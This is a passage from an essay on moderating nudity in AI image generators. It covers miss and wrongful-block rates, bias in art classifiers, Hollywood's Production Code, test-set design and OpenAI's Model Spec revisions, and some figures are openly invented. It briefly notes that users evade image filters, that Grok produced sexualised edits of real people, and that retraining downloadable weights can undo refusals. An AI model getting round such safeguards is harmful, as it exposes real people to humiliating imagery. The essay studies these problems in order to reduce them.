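| Adult nudity or sexual content, without a real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
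| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |

The system missed very little self-harm but blocked more harmless videos on that subject than on the others. It missed more violence than self-harm but blocked fewer harmless videos on the subject. In sexual videos, it made both errors less often when a real person appeared, perhaps because the rules for real people require less judgement.

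OpenAI's reports on its later image models include more detail about misses, but those for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no wrongful-block rate. A generator that refused every request would score perfectly on a test that counts only misses.

The tests in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) also show why a company should measure what finally reaches the user. The checks on requests and finished pictures together caught 96.1 per cent of forbidden pictures in standard mode, but only 87.5 per cent in a mode where the model reasons before drawing. However, the reasoning model drew forbidden pictures in only 6.7 per cent of attempts in the first place, compared with 22.0 per cent in standard mode. After the checks, about 99 per cent of attempts were safe in both modes.

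Small tests can make a system look more reliable than the evidence supports. The 0.52 per cent miss rate for sexual content in Images 2.5 is consistent with one missed picture in 193 prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 3 per cent. OpenAI noted that none of the differences in miss rates between Images 2.5 and the previous model was statistically significant.

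### Classifiers and artistic nudes

In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three publicly available classifiers that sort pictures into safe and unsafe, as substitutes for the classifiers that social networks keep secret. An artists' campaign, Don't Delete Art, gave them 143 works of contemporary art that social networks had removed. They added 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit.

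| Classifier | Censored contemporary art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector, which the dating app Bumble developed, flagged the least art, but it also let through more than a quarter of the pornography. It flagged less nudity in general and was no better at recognising art. The researchers counted every flagged artwork as an error. A company might disagree about some of them, since some contemporary art is deliberately explicit.

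Two of the three classifiers flagged women significantly more often than men. On WikiArt, NudeNet flagged 8.3 per cent of women and 5.5 per cent of men, while Private Detector flagged 7.7 and 4.5 per cent. The painter's style mattered too. All three classifiers flagged 11 of 53 works by the Russian painter Zinaida Serebriakova but only 3 of 54 by Modigliani, whose nudes are less realistic.

After further training on art, all three classifiers did better on WikiArt, but only OpenNSFW2 did better on the censored works, flagging 42.1 per cent of them, down from 47.9. NudeNet barely changed, and Private Detector got much worse, flagging 42.1 per cent, up from 21.5. A model that compared each picture with phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Porn" did better, accepting 84.7 per cent of the censored art. It also accepted 17 per cent of the pornography, mostly pictures with refined poses and soft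 lighting. The Cincinnati jurors had the same difficulty, because a picture alone doesn't always show whether it is art.

### Rules that fall harder on some people

An average error rate can look acceptable even when most of the errors affect one group. The older codes have examples of this at every stage, from how a rule was worded to how officials applied it.

In 1954, American comic-book publishers adopted a code that banned ridiculing or attacking any racial group. Soon afterwards, EC Comics submitted "Judgment Day", a science-fiction story it had published in 1953. An astronaut visits a planet where orange robots keep otherwise identical blue robots in worse jobs and a separate part of town. He decides that the planet isn't ready to join the galactic republic. The last panel shows him with his helmet off and reveals that he is Black.

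According to the publisher, William Gaines, and the writer, Al Feldstein, the code's administrator told them that the astronaut couldn't be Black. No clause in the code supported this objection from the administrator, a former judge named Charles Murphy. When Gaines threatened to tell the press, Murphy asked them to remove the beads of sweat from the astronaut's face instead. They refused and printed the story unchanged in early 1956, in the last comic book EC published.

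If Murphy's office had kept statistics, this would have been one disputed panel among thousands of approved pages. The bias would have shown up clearly only if someone had submitted the same story with a white astronaut.

In Canada, the main problem was which parcels customs officers opened. Little Sisters, a gay and lesbian bookshop in Vancouver, imported most of its stock from the United States. For years officers held up its shipments and seized books as obscene, including titles that other shops and the public library carried. Their manual treated pictures of anal sex as obscene until 1994, about two years after government lawyers had advised them that this was wrong.

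In *Little Sisters Book and Art Emporium v. Canada* (2000), the Supreme Court of Canada found that customs officers had discriminated against the shop. The majority blamed the officers and their procedures, and upheld most of the law, including the obscenity test from *Butler*. It struck down only the part that made importers prove their goods were not obscene. Three judges would have gone further because they thought a law that officials had misused for so long needed better built-in safeguards.

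I think the dissenters had the better argument, though the majority was right that the same statute could have been applied fairly.

A company can repeat the customs officers' mistake without a biased rule or a biased classifier. If staff review accounts mainly after complaints, and some users make a habit of reporting gay couples, those couples' accounts will be reviewed more often. Each review could end in a wrongful block, so the couples face a higher risk even if reviewers make errors at the same rate for everyone.

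Meta's rule on adult nudity was itself uneven, because it generally allowed men's nipples and banned women's. Its Oversight Board criticised the rule in January 2023, in a case about two Instagram posts by a couple who identify as transgender and non-binary. The couple had posted bare-chested photographs of themselves, with their nipples covered, while writing about transgender healthcare and raising money for one partner's chest surgery. Meta removed both posts under a different rule, on sexual solicitation, and later accepted that this was a mistake.

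The rule had exceptions for situations such as breastfeeding and surgery, which the Board found extensive and confusing. Reviewers also had to decide a person's sex from a photograph to apply it. The Board recommended new criteria that didn't discriminate by sex or gender. Meta would not have reached this conclusion through an ordinary count of errors, because a reviewer who removed a woman's picture and allowed a man's had followed the rule correctly.

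### Suggestion in Hollywood films

The company also has to decide whether a picture that only hints at something forbidden counts as a miss. Hollywood's reviewers dealt with such hints constantly. In *Baby Face* (1933), Barbara Stanwyck plays a woman who sleeps her way up through a bank, and the film shows her promotions by moving the camera up the outside of the building from one department's windows to the next.

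The film historian Lea Jacobs studied the industry's files on films of this kind in *The Wages of Sin* (1991). She argues that reviewers, besides cutting scenes, shaped how films told their stories through their negotiations with the studios. The two sides could often settle a dispute by making an event less definite.

Breen, for example, warned Warner Bros. that one scene in the script of *Casablanca* (1942) suggested a sexual affair between Rick and Ilsa. He proposed replacing the fade-out, which would imply that more time had passed, with a dissolve, and removing any bed or couch from the next shot. In the finished film the two embrace, the picture dissolves to an airport tower for a few seconds, and then Rick is standing at the window with a cigarette. Maltby argues in an essay about those seconds that the film gives viewers evidence both that the two slept together and that they didn't.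 The cigarette suggests that they did, while the conversation seems to continue as if nothing had happened.

The review office wanted suggestion here. Maltby quotes a 1931 letter in which Jason Joy described scenes that sophisticated viewers could interpret but that "would mean nothing to the unsophisticated and inexperienced". A child could see a kiss and a tower while a parent saw an affair, and the studio could sell tickets to both. The Code's drafters might have liked this less, since they had warned that hints could be more alluring than plain nudity.

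The Code treated homosexuality differently, banning any "inference" of it. Breen objected to the script of *The Maltese Falcon* (1941) because it made the crook Joel Cairo recognisably gay. The film kept his gardenia scent and fussy manner, and many viewers understood that he was gay. Under the Code's wording, this was a miss. But such hints were also one of the few ways gay characters could reach the screen, usually as villains or jokes, so the ban still did harm.

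Users can evade the filters on image generators too.

When an image only hints at nudity, the company uses the purpose of the clause to decide whether it counts as a miss. A woman in a bath full of foam doesn't count, because users who didn't ask for nudity don't see any. If someone edits a colleague's photograph to put her behind a steamed-up shower door, the company counts the result as a miss, since it could humiliate her as much as the leotards that Grok drew after X banned bikinis. The clause on real people already covers this picture, because it forbids edits that make a photograph sexual.

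### A test set for the nudity rule

The company needs test prompts for every clause and exception. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) divides a nudity policy into triggers, such as visible genitals, and exemptions, such as medical illustrations or nudity in sumo wrestling. The company turns each exemption into several permitted requests. It then pairs each request with a forbidden one that differs as little as possible, as Cheng and colleagues did.

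| Subject | Permitted | Forbidden partner |
|---|---|---|
| Art | A life-drawing study of a seated nude | The same model in a sexual pose |
| Medicine | A diagram of a breast self-examination | The same diagram in a photographic style, for a user in the teen tier |
| Everyday scenes | A mother breastfeeding in a café, with the nipple covered | The same picture with the nipple showing, on the default setting |
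| Real people | A colleague's photograph with a new background | The same photograph with the colleague in underwear |
| Misleading words | A naked mole-rat | A naked man holding a mole-rat at a birthday party |

The number of prompts depends on how serious a miss would be. If a test of 300 forbidden prompts produces no misses, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate is below 1 per cent. It needs about 3,000 prompts without a miss to show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, so it puts most of its effort into testing the clause on real people. Generating sexual images of children would be a crime in many countries, even as a test, so staff disconnect the image model when testing the clause on such images and check only whether the system refuses the request.

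Staff also write versions of each prompt that differ only in who appears. Nobody made this comparison for "Judgment Day". They sort the results by the finished picture because generators don't always draw the person requested. Dai and colleagues found that where Qwen-Image had a strong stereotype, 31 per cent of its pictures showed the stereotype even though the prompt asked for the opposite. Several people label each picture because raters often disagree, and the company records how often they do.

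The first report covers invented adults, shown to adult users on the default setting. Each row uses 2,000 permitted and 500 forbidden prompts, and the results are as imaginary as the company:

| People in the picture | Permitted pictures blocked | Forbidden pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Men | 1.2% | 22.0% |
| Two women or two men in bed, under a duvet | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| A woman and a man in bed, under a duvet | 1.8% | 3.4% |
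| Women with darker skin | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Women with lighter skin | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| Larger women | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Thinner women | 1.6% | 4.4% |

The small difference between darker and lighter skin could easily be chance. The gap between the couples is much too large to be chance, and it comes from a fault in the classifier, because the rule treats every couple alike. The gap between larger and thinner women is also the classifier's fault. Riccio and colleagues note that older classifiers that measured the amount of visible skin were also especially likely to misjudge larger people in bikinis. The company can relabel pictures of both groups, retrain the classifier and run the same prompts again.

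The 22 per cent for men has a different cause. Of the 110 misses, 90 were men with bare chests at beaches and swimming pools. The company's rule requires the generator to cover "nipples" in everyday scenes without specifying whose, and the people who labelled the training pictures assumed it meant women's. Correcting the classifier to match the rule would make the generator cover male swimmers' chests, while adding the word "female" to the rule would reproduce the one that the Oversight Board criticised.

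Staff find another problem when they ask for two sumo wrestlers in a bout. The generator puts both men in shorts, but the report doesn't count this as an error because nobody had listed sport among the subjects that call for nudity.

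## Revising the rules and knowing how far they reach

The invented company's error report revealed two mistakes in the wording of its nudity rule, one about male swimmers' chests and one about sumo wrestlers, but the company has no procedure for correcting them. Hollywood's trade association had a similar problem with the Production Code. It amended the Code at irregular intervals, sometimes only after a film had openly broken it, and by the 1950s some film-makers had found they could do without the association's approval.

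### Films without a seal

Before 1948, a film without a PCA seal had few places to play. The largest studios owned all or part of 17 per cent of American cinemas in 1945, and those cinemas brought in 45 per cent of film rental income. Studios also sold films to independent cinemas in packages (block booking), so an owner who wanted the hits had to take the rest and had little room in the schedule for an unsealed film.

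On 3 May 1948 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Paramount Pictures* that block booking and the studios' ownership of cinema chains broke antitrust law. The studios had to give up their cinemas, which took several years. The ruling also removed the PCA's main sanction, because the new owners could book any film they thought would sell tickets.

The director Otto Preminger tested this in 1953 with *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy about a young woman who tells two suitors that she plans to stay a virgin until marriage. The PCA refused it a seal. United Artists released it anyway, becoming the first member of the trade association to distribute a film without one. Kansas's film board banned it, and the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the ban in 1955. The film cost $400,000 to make and earned $3.5 million in rentals in the United States and Canada.

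Preminger's *The Man with the Golden Arm* (1955) was about a heroin addict. Only four years earlier, the association had restored its flat ban on showing the drug trade, so United Artists again released a film without a seal. In 1956 the association relaxed the ban and revised the Code to allow films about prostitution and interracial relationships.

The ban on interracial romance was already out of date, because the PCA had approved *Pinky*, a drama on the subject, in 1949. For seven years, a writer who relied on the published Code would have avoided a story that the PCA was willing to approve. The Code also led MGM to cancel a remake of *Anna Christie* twice, in 1940 and 1946, because the heroine couldn't be a prostitute.

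The association's president died in 1963, and two factions fought over the succession for three years while the PCA applied the Code erratically. During that time the association made an exception for the bare breasts in *The Pawnbroker*. It called the film a "special and unique case", and The New York Times reported that the decision would not set a precedent, but other producers could learn from the same report that exceptions were possible.

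In 1966 Jack Valenti, the association's new president, negotiated over the language in *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* The studio removed the word "screw" but kept "hump the hostess", and cinemas agreed to admit young people only with an adult. The same year the association replaced the long Code with eleven points based on community standards and good taste. When it refused *Blowup* a seal, MGM released the film under the name of a company invented for the purpose. Age ratings replaced the Code in 1968.

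### Why the Code failed

Changing public taste only partly explains the end of Hollywood's code in 1968. Audiences had bought plenty of tickets for racy films in the early 1930s, yet the studios could still stop making them in 1934. In the 1950s, many filmgoers also watched television, which had an even stricter code than Hollywood's. But television stations needed government licences, so they had more to fear from a scandal than cinemas did.

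Court rulings, especially *Burstyn*, reduced the threat of government censorship that had led the studios to adopt the Code. But a ruling against a state board couldn't force a cinema to show a film that lacked the Code's seal.

The studios had a commercial reason to revise the Code. Television was keeping people at home, so cinemas needed to offer something it couldn't, and European films that ignored the Code were drawing audiences.

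The studios' loss of their cinemas probably mattered most, because the other pressures could have little effect until somebody was willing to show the films. But it wasn't enough by itself, since five years passed between the *Paramount* decision and *The Moon Is Blue*, and the association made the Code stricter midway through.

Outside pressure had also helped keep the Code in force. After its 1934 campaign, the Legion of Decency became a permanent rating service for about twenty million American Catholics. It graded films A (unobjectionable), B (objectionable in part) or C (condemned), and from 1938 it asked that parishioners renew their pledge every year. Studios changed films to avoid a C. Columbia, for instance, cut fifteen lines of dialogue from *This Thing Called Love*, and the Legion raised the film's grade to B.

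The Legion was often stricter than the PCA, so it could still oppose a film that had a PCA seal. In 1956 the PCA passed *Baby Doll* and the Legion condemned it, but not all other religious leaders agreed with the Legion. By the end of the decade a boycott no longer reliably ruined a film, and some young Catholics treated a C (condemned) rating as a recommendation. The Legion added grades for adult films after 1957, and the Church reorganised it under a new name in 1965. The studios then had less to gain from obeying the Code, whatever they thought of it.

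### Pictures made outside the company's service

The Code bound only the companies that had agreed to it, and they found ways around it. Columbia had promised not to distribute films without the Code's seal, but the promise didn't cover subsidiaries. In 1956 Columbia bought an art-house distributor, Kingsley, and used it to release *And God Created Woman*. Within about a decade all the major studios were distributing foreign art films. X's restrictions on Grok left a similar gap because they didn't cover the separate Grok app.

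A company can close gaps of this kind by applying its rule to every product it owns. It can't do the same for image models with downloadable weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model privately. The company then loses three of the five places where it can apply a rule, because the user can remove the checks on requests and pictures, and nobody reviews the account. Further training can undo the model's refusals. Filtering the training data lasts longest, but users can train the model on nudes themselves.

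Nobody can see what people generate on their own computers, so it is hard to know how much image-making has moved there. The Anderegg case shows that one person can make thousands of images this way. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a downloadable model safely handled far fewer harmful requests than ChatGPT did. But people make billions of images with OpenAI's tools each week, which suggests that a great many still prefer a hosted service.

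Other companies control some of the ways people get access to these models, much as the studios controlled the cinemas. Apple keeps pornographic apps out of its store. In 2021 Mastercard began requiring banks to ensure that adult sites document the age and consent of everyone shown. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share image models, banned models and pictures depicting real people after pressure from payment firms. It lost its card-payment provider the same month. Models that people had already downloaded continued to work.

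Pressure through payment firms can also remove harmless work. In July 2025 itch.io, a shop for independent games, hid all its adult titles from search after payment firms lobbied by an Australian campaign group raised concerns. The group had to influence only a few companies, while the Legion had to persuade millions of film-goers. In both cases, the artists who lost sales had no say.

### Whether a rule helps when alternatives exist

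A refusal can prevent some pictures even if the user could make them elsewhere, and the Grok episode is strong evidence of this. Software for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, but Grok's output rose about fourteenfold when X put an editing tool under every photograph. Many of the people who used it had presumably never bothered with the alternatives. If making the pictures easier to get has such a large effect, making them harder to get should prevent some of them.

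A rule prevents less harm as more refused users go elsewhere. Let *H* be the harm it would prevent if every refused user gave up, *s* the share who get the picture from another source, and *W* the harm done by its wrongful blocks. The rule is worth having if (1 − *s*)*H* is greater than *W*. It keeps four-fifths of its benefit if 20 per cent go elsewhere, but if 90 per cent do, *H* has to be more than ten times *W* for the rule to be worth having.

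The rule against undressing a colleague probably passes even then, since the harm is severe and few harmless requests resemble it. The clause on unrequested nudity hardly depends on *s*, because nobody switches generators to get nudity they didn't ask for. But wrongly refusing figure drawings does additional harm, because some of the artists will move to a downloadable model, where no check protects anyone if they or their friends later ask for something worse.

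### Versions, changes and precedents

Film-makers can plan around the British film board's revisions because they come only every four or five years and take effect on a fixed date. That pace would be too slow for an image generator. A company that set its rules in May 2024 and waited four years to revise them would have no rule designed for the editing tools of 2026.

OpenAI revises its Model Spec much more often. This is a public document about how its models should behave, mostly in conversation, so it isn't a list of forbidden pictures, but a content rule could use the same methods. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* cover five updates in under fourteen months:

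| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Principles for models that take actions in the world, and a separate top level for rules that nobody can override |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on users who show signs of delusion or mania, and on emotional reliance |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer principles for teenagers, and removal of guidance written for older models |
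| 29 October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values, such as minimising harm |

The August version deleted rules that were no longer useful. Drafters of film codes seldom did this without a dispute. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some rules compensate for a model's limited intelligence. For example, earlier models had to be told to show their working on hard calculations, but later ones learned to do it in training.

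Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the document, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Changes usually follow public complaints, problems in testing, new safety policies or new products. The company also collected public views, which influenced the September 2025 version, but its own employees still make the final decision. Frequent changes are hard for users to follow. OpenAI recognises this and wants the document to evolve "without turning into an unstable moving target".

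Each version of the Model Spec has its own dated web address, so a reader can compare the text that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October with the one from a year later. Mowshowitz (2026) made that comparison in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He thought the two texts were similar in philosophy and practice, but found that a principle about controlling the side effects of a model's actions had moved from the top level to one that users can override, a change OpenAI had listed in its changelog. OpenAI had also removed sections called "love humanity" and "be curious" and described this as deleting style guidance, but Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity isn't a matter of style.

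His first example shows that moving a clause can matter as much as rewriting it. His second shows that a list of changes should include the old wording, because readers may not accept the company's description of what it removed.

Rewriting the rules also doesn't change the software. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October version of its Spec. OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do. That may be reasonable for a document about general conduct, but if users read that an image generator allows a diagram and then get a refusal, they will think the published rule is false.

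Tests can show how closely a model follows its written rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. Newer models did better, but OpenAI noted that a small part of the improvement came from testing older models against more recent policies. Similarly, when an image company changes a rule, the number of failures can rise or fall even if the generator's output hasn't changed, so staff should run the old and new tests side by side.

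No written rule will cover every picture, so reviewers also need a record of past decisions. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution, which needs later rulings to settle cases that its drafters didn't foresee. The PCA made thousands of such rulings, but in confidential letters to studios. Its surviving files, which cover more than 5,000 films, went to a library in 1987, nearly twenty years after the Code ended.

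A useful record contains hard cases and the reasons for deciding them. Mowshowitz complained that many of the Spec's new examples had obvious answers and so were little help with difficult ones. The association said that *The Pawnbroker* set "no precedent" but didn't explain why. If it had written down what made the film unique, perhaps that the nudity belonged to a serious film about a Holocaust survivor, the next producer would have known whether his film qualified.

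Reviewers who follow precedent may also end up allowing something that nobody would have approved at the start, if each decision is slightly more lenient than the last. This may have happened with gun violence in PG-13 films. Staff should therefore compare a new case with the rule's purpose as well as with the most recent decision.

### A revision clause for the nudity rule

The invented company combines OpenAI's dated versions with the British board's regular survey:

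- *Every version of this rule has a number, a date and a permanent web address. The company publishes the old words, the new words and the reason for each change. Moving a clause, or letting a setting override it, counts as a change.*
- *A new version takes effect when the generator passes the tests for it. The company can tighten the clauses on children and real people at once.*
- *Reviewers record each hard decision with its reason, and publish a summary that identifies nobody. Later reviewers follow it until a named member of staff overrules it in writing.*
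- *Staff review the whole rule every year and repeat the public survey every two years. They delete any clause whose purpose nobody can still explain.*
- *A review starts early if the law changes, if the generator gains a new ability, or if one group's error rate is more than twice another's.*
- *The rule covers every app, developer interface and subsidiary through which the company offers the generator. The company does not release the model's weights.*

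Because of the last sentence, researchers can't examine the model as closely, and a hospital can't run it on its own computers to keep patients' photographs private. The company accepts these drawbacks because it couldn't enforce the rule about real people on a copy it doesn't control.

Its first revision deals with the swimmers and the wrestlers. Staff initially want to add sport to the subjects that call for nudity, until somebody notices that the teen tier shows those subjects only as drawings, paintings or sculpture. A 15-year-old could then get a watercolour of a swimming race but not a realistic picture of one. They change the clause on everyday scenes instead:

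| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | *In everyday scenes, the generator covers nipples, buttocks and genitals unless an adult user has switched on non-sexual nudity.* | *The same, except that at beaches, at pools and in sport, adults may wear what people usually wear there, even if it leaves the chest or buttocks bare.* |
| A man in swimming trunks | Cover his chest | Allow |
| Two sumo wrestlers in a bout | Put them in shorts | Allow |
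| A woman sunbathing topless | Cover her chest | Depends on the beach |

The new clause doesn't mention men or women, but custom treats them differently, so part of the unfairness the Oversight Board criticised remains. The company publishes this objection beside the change and adds a question about topless sunbathing to its next survey.

At the first yearly review, staff also read the record of failed appeals and find 140 from people who wanted to preview surgery on their own photographs. The reviewers had correctly refused them all, but so many similar refusals make a good case for verified clinic accounts. The company agrees to try these accounts with one hospital.
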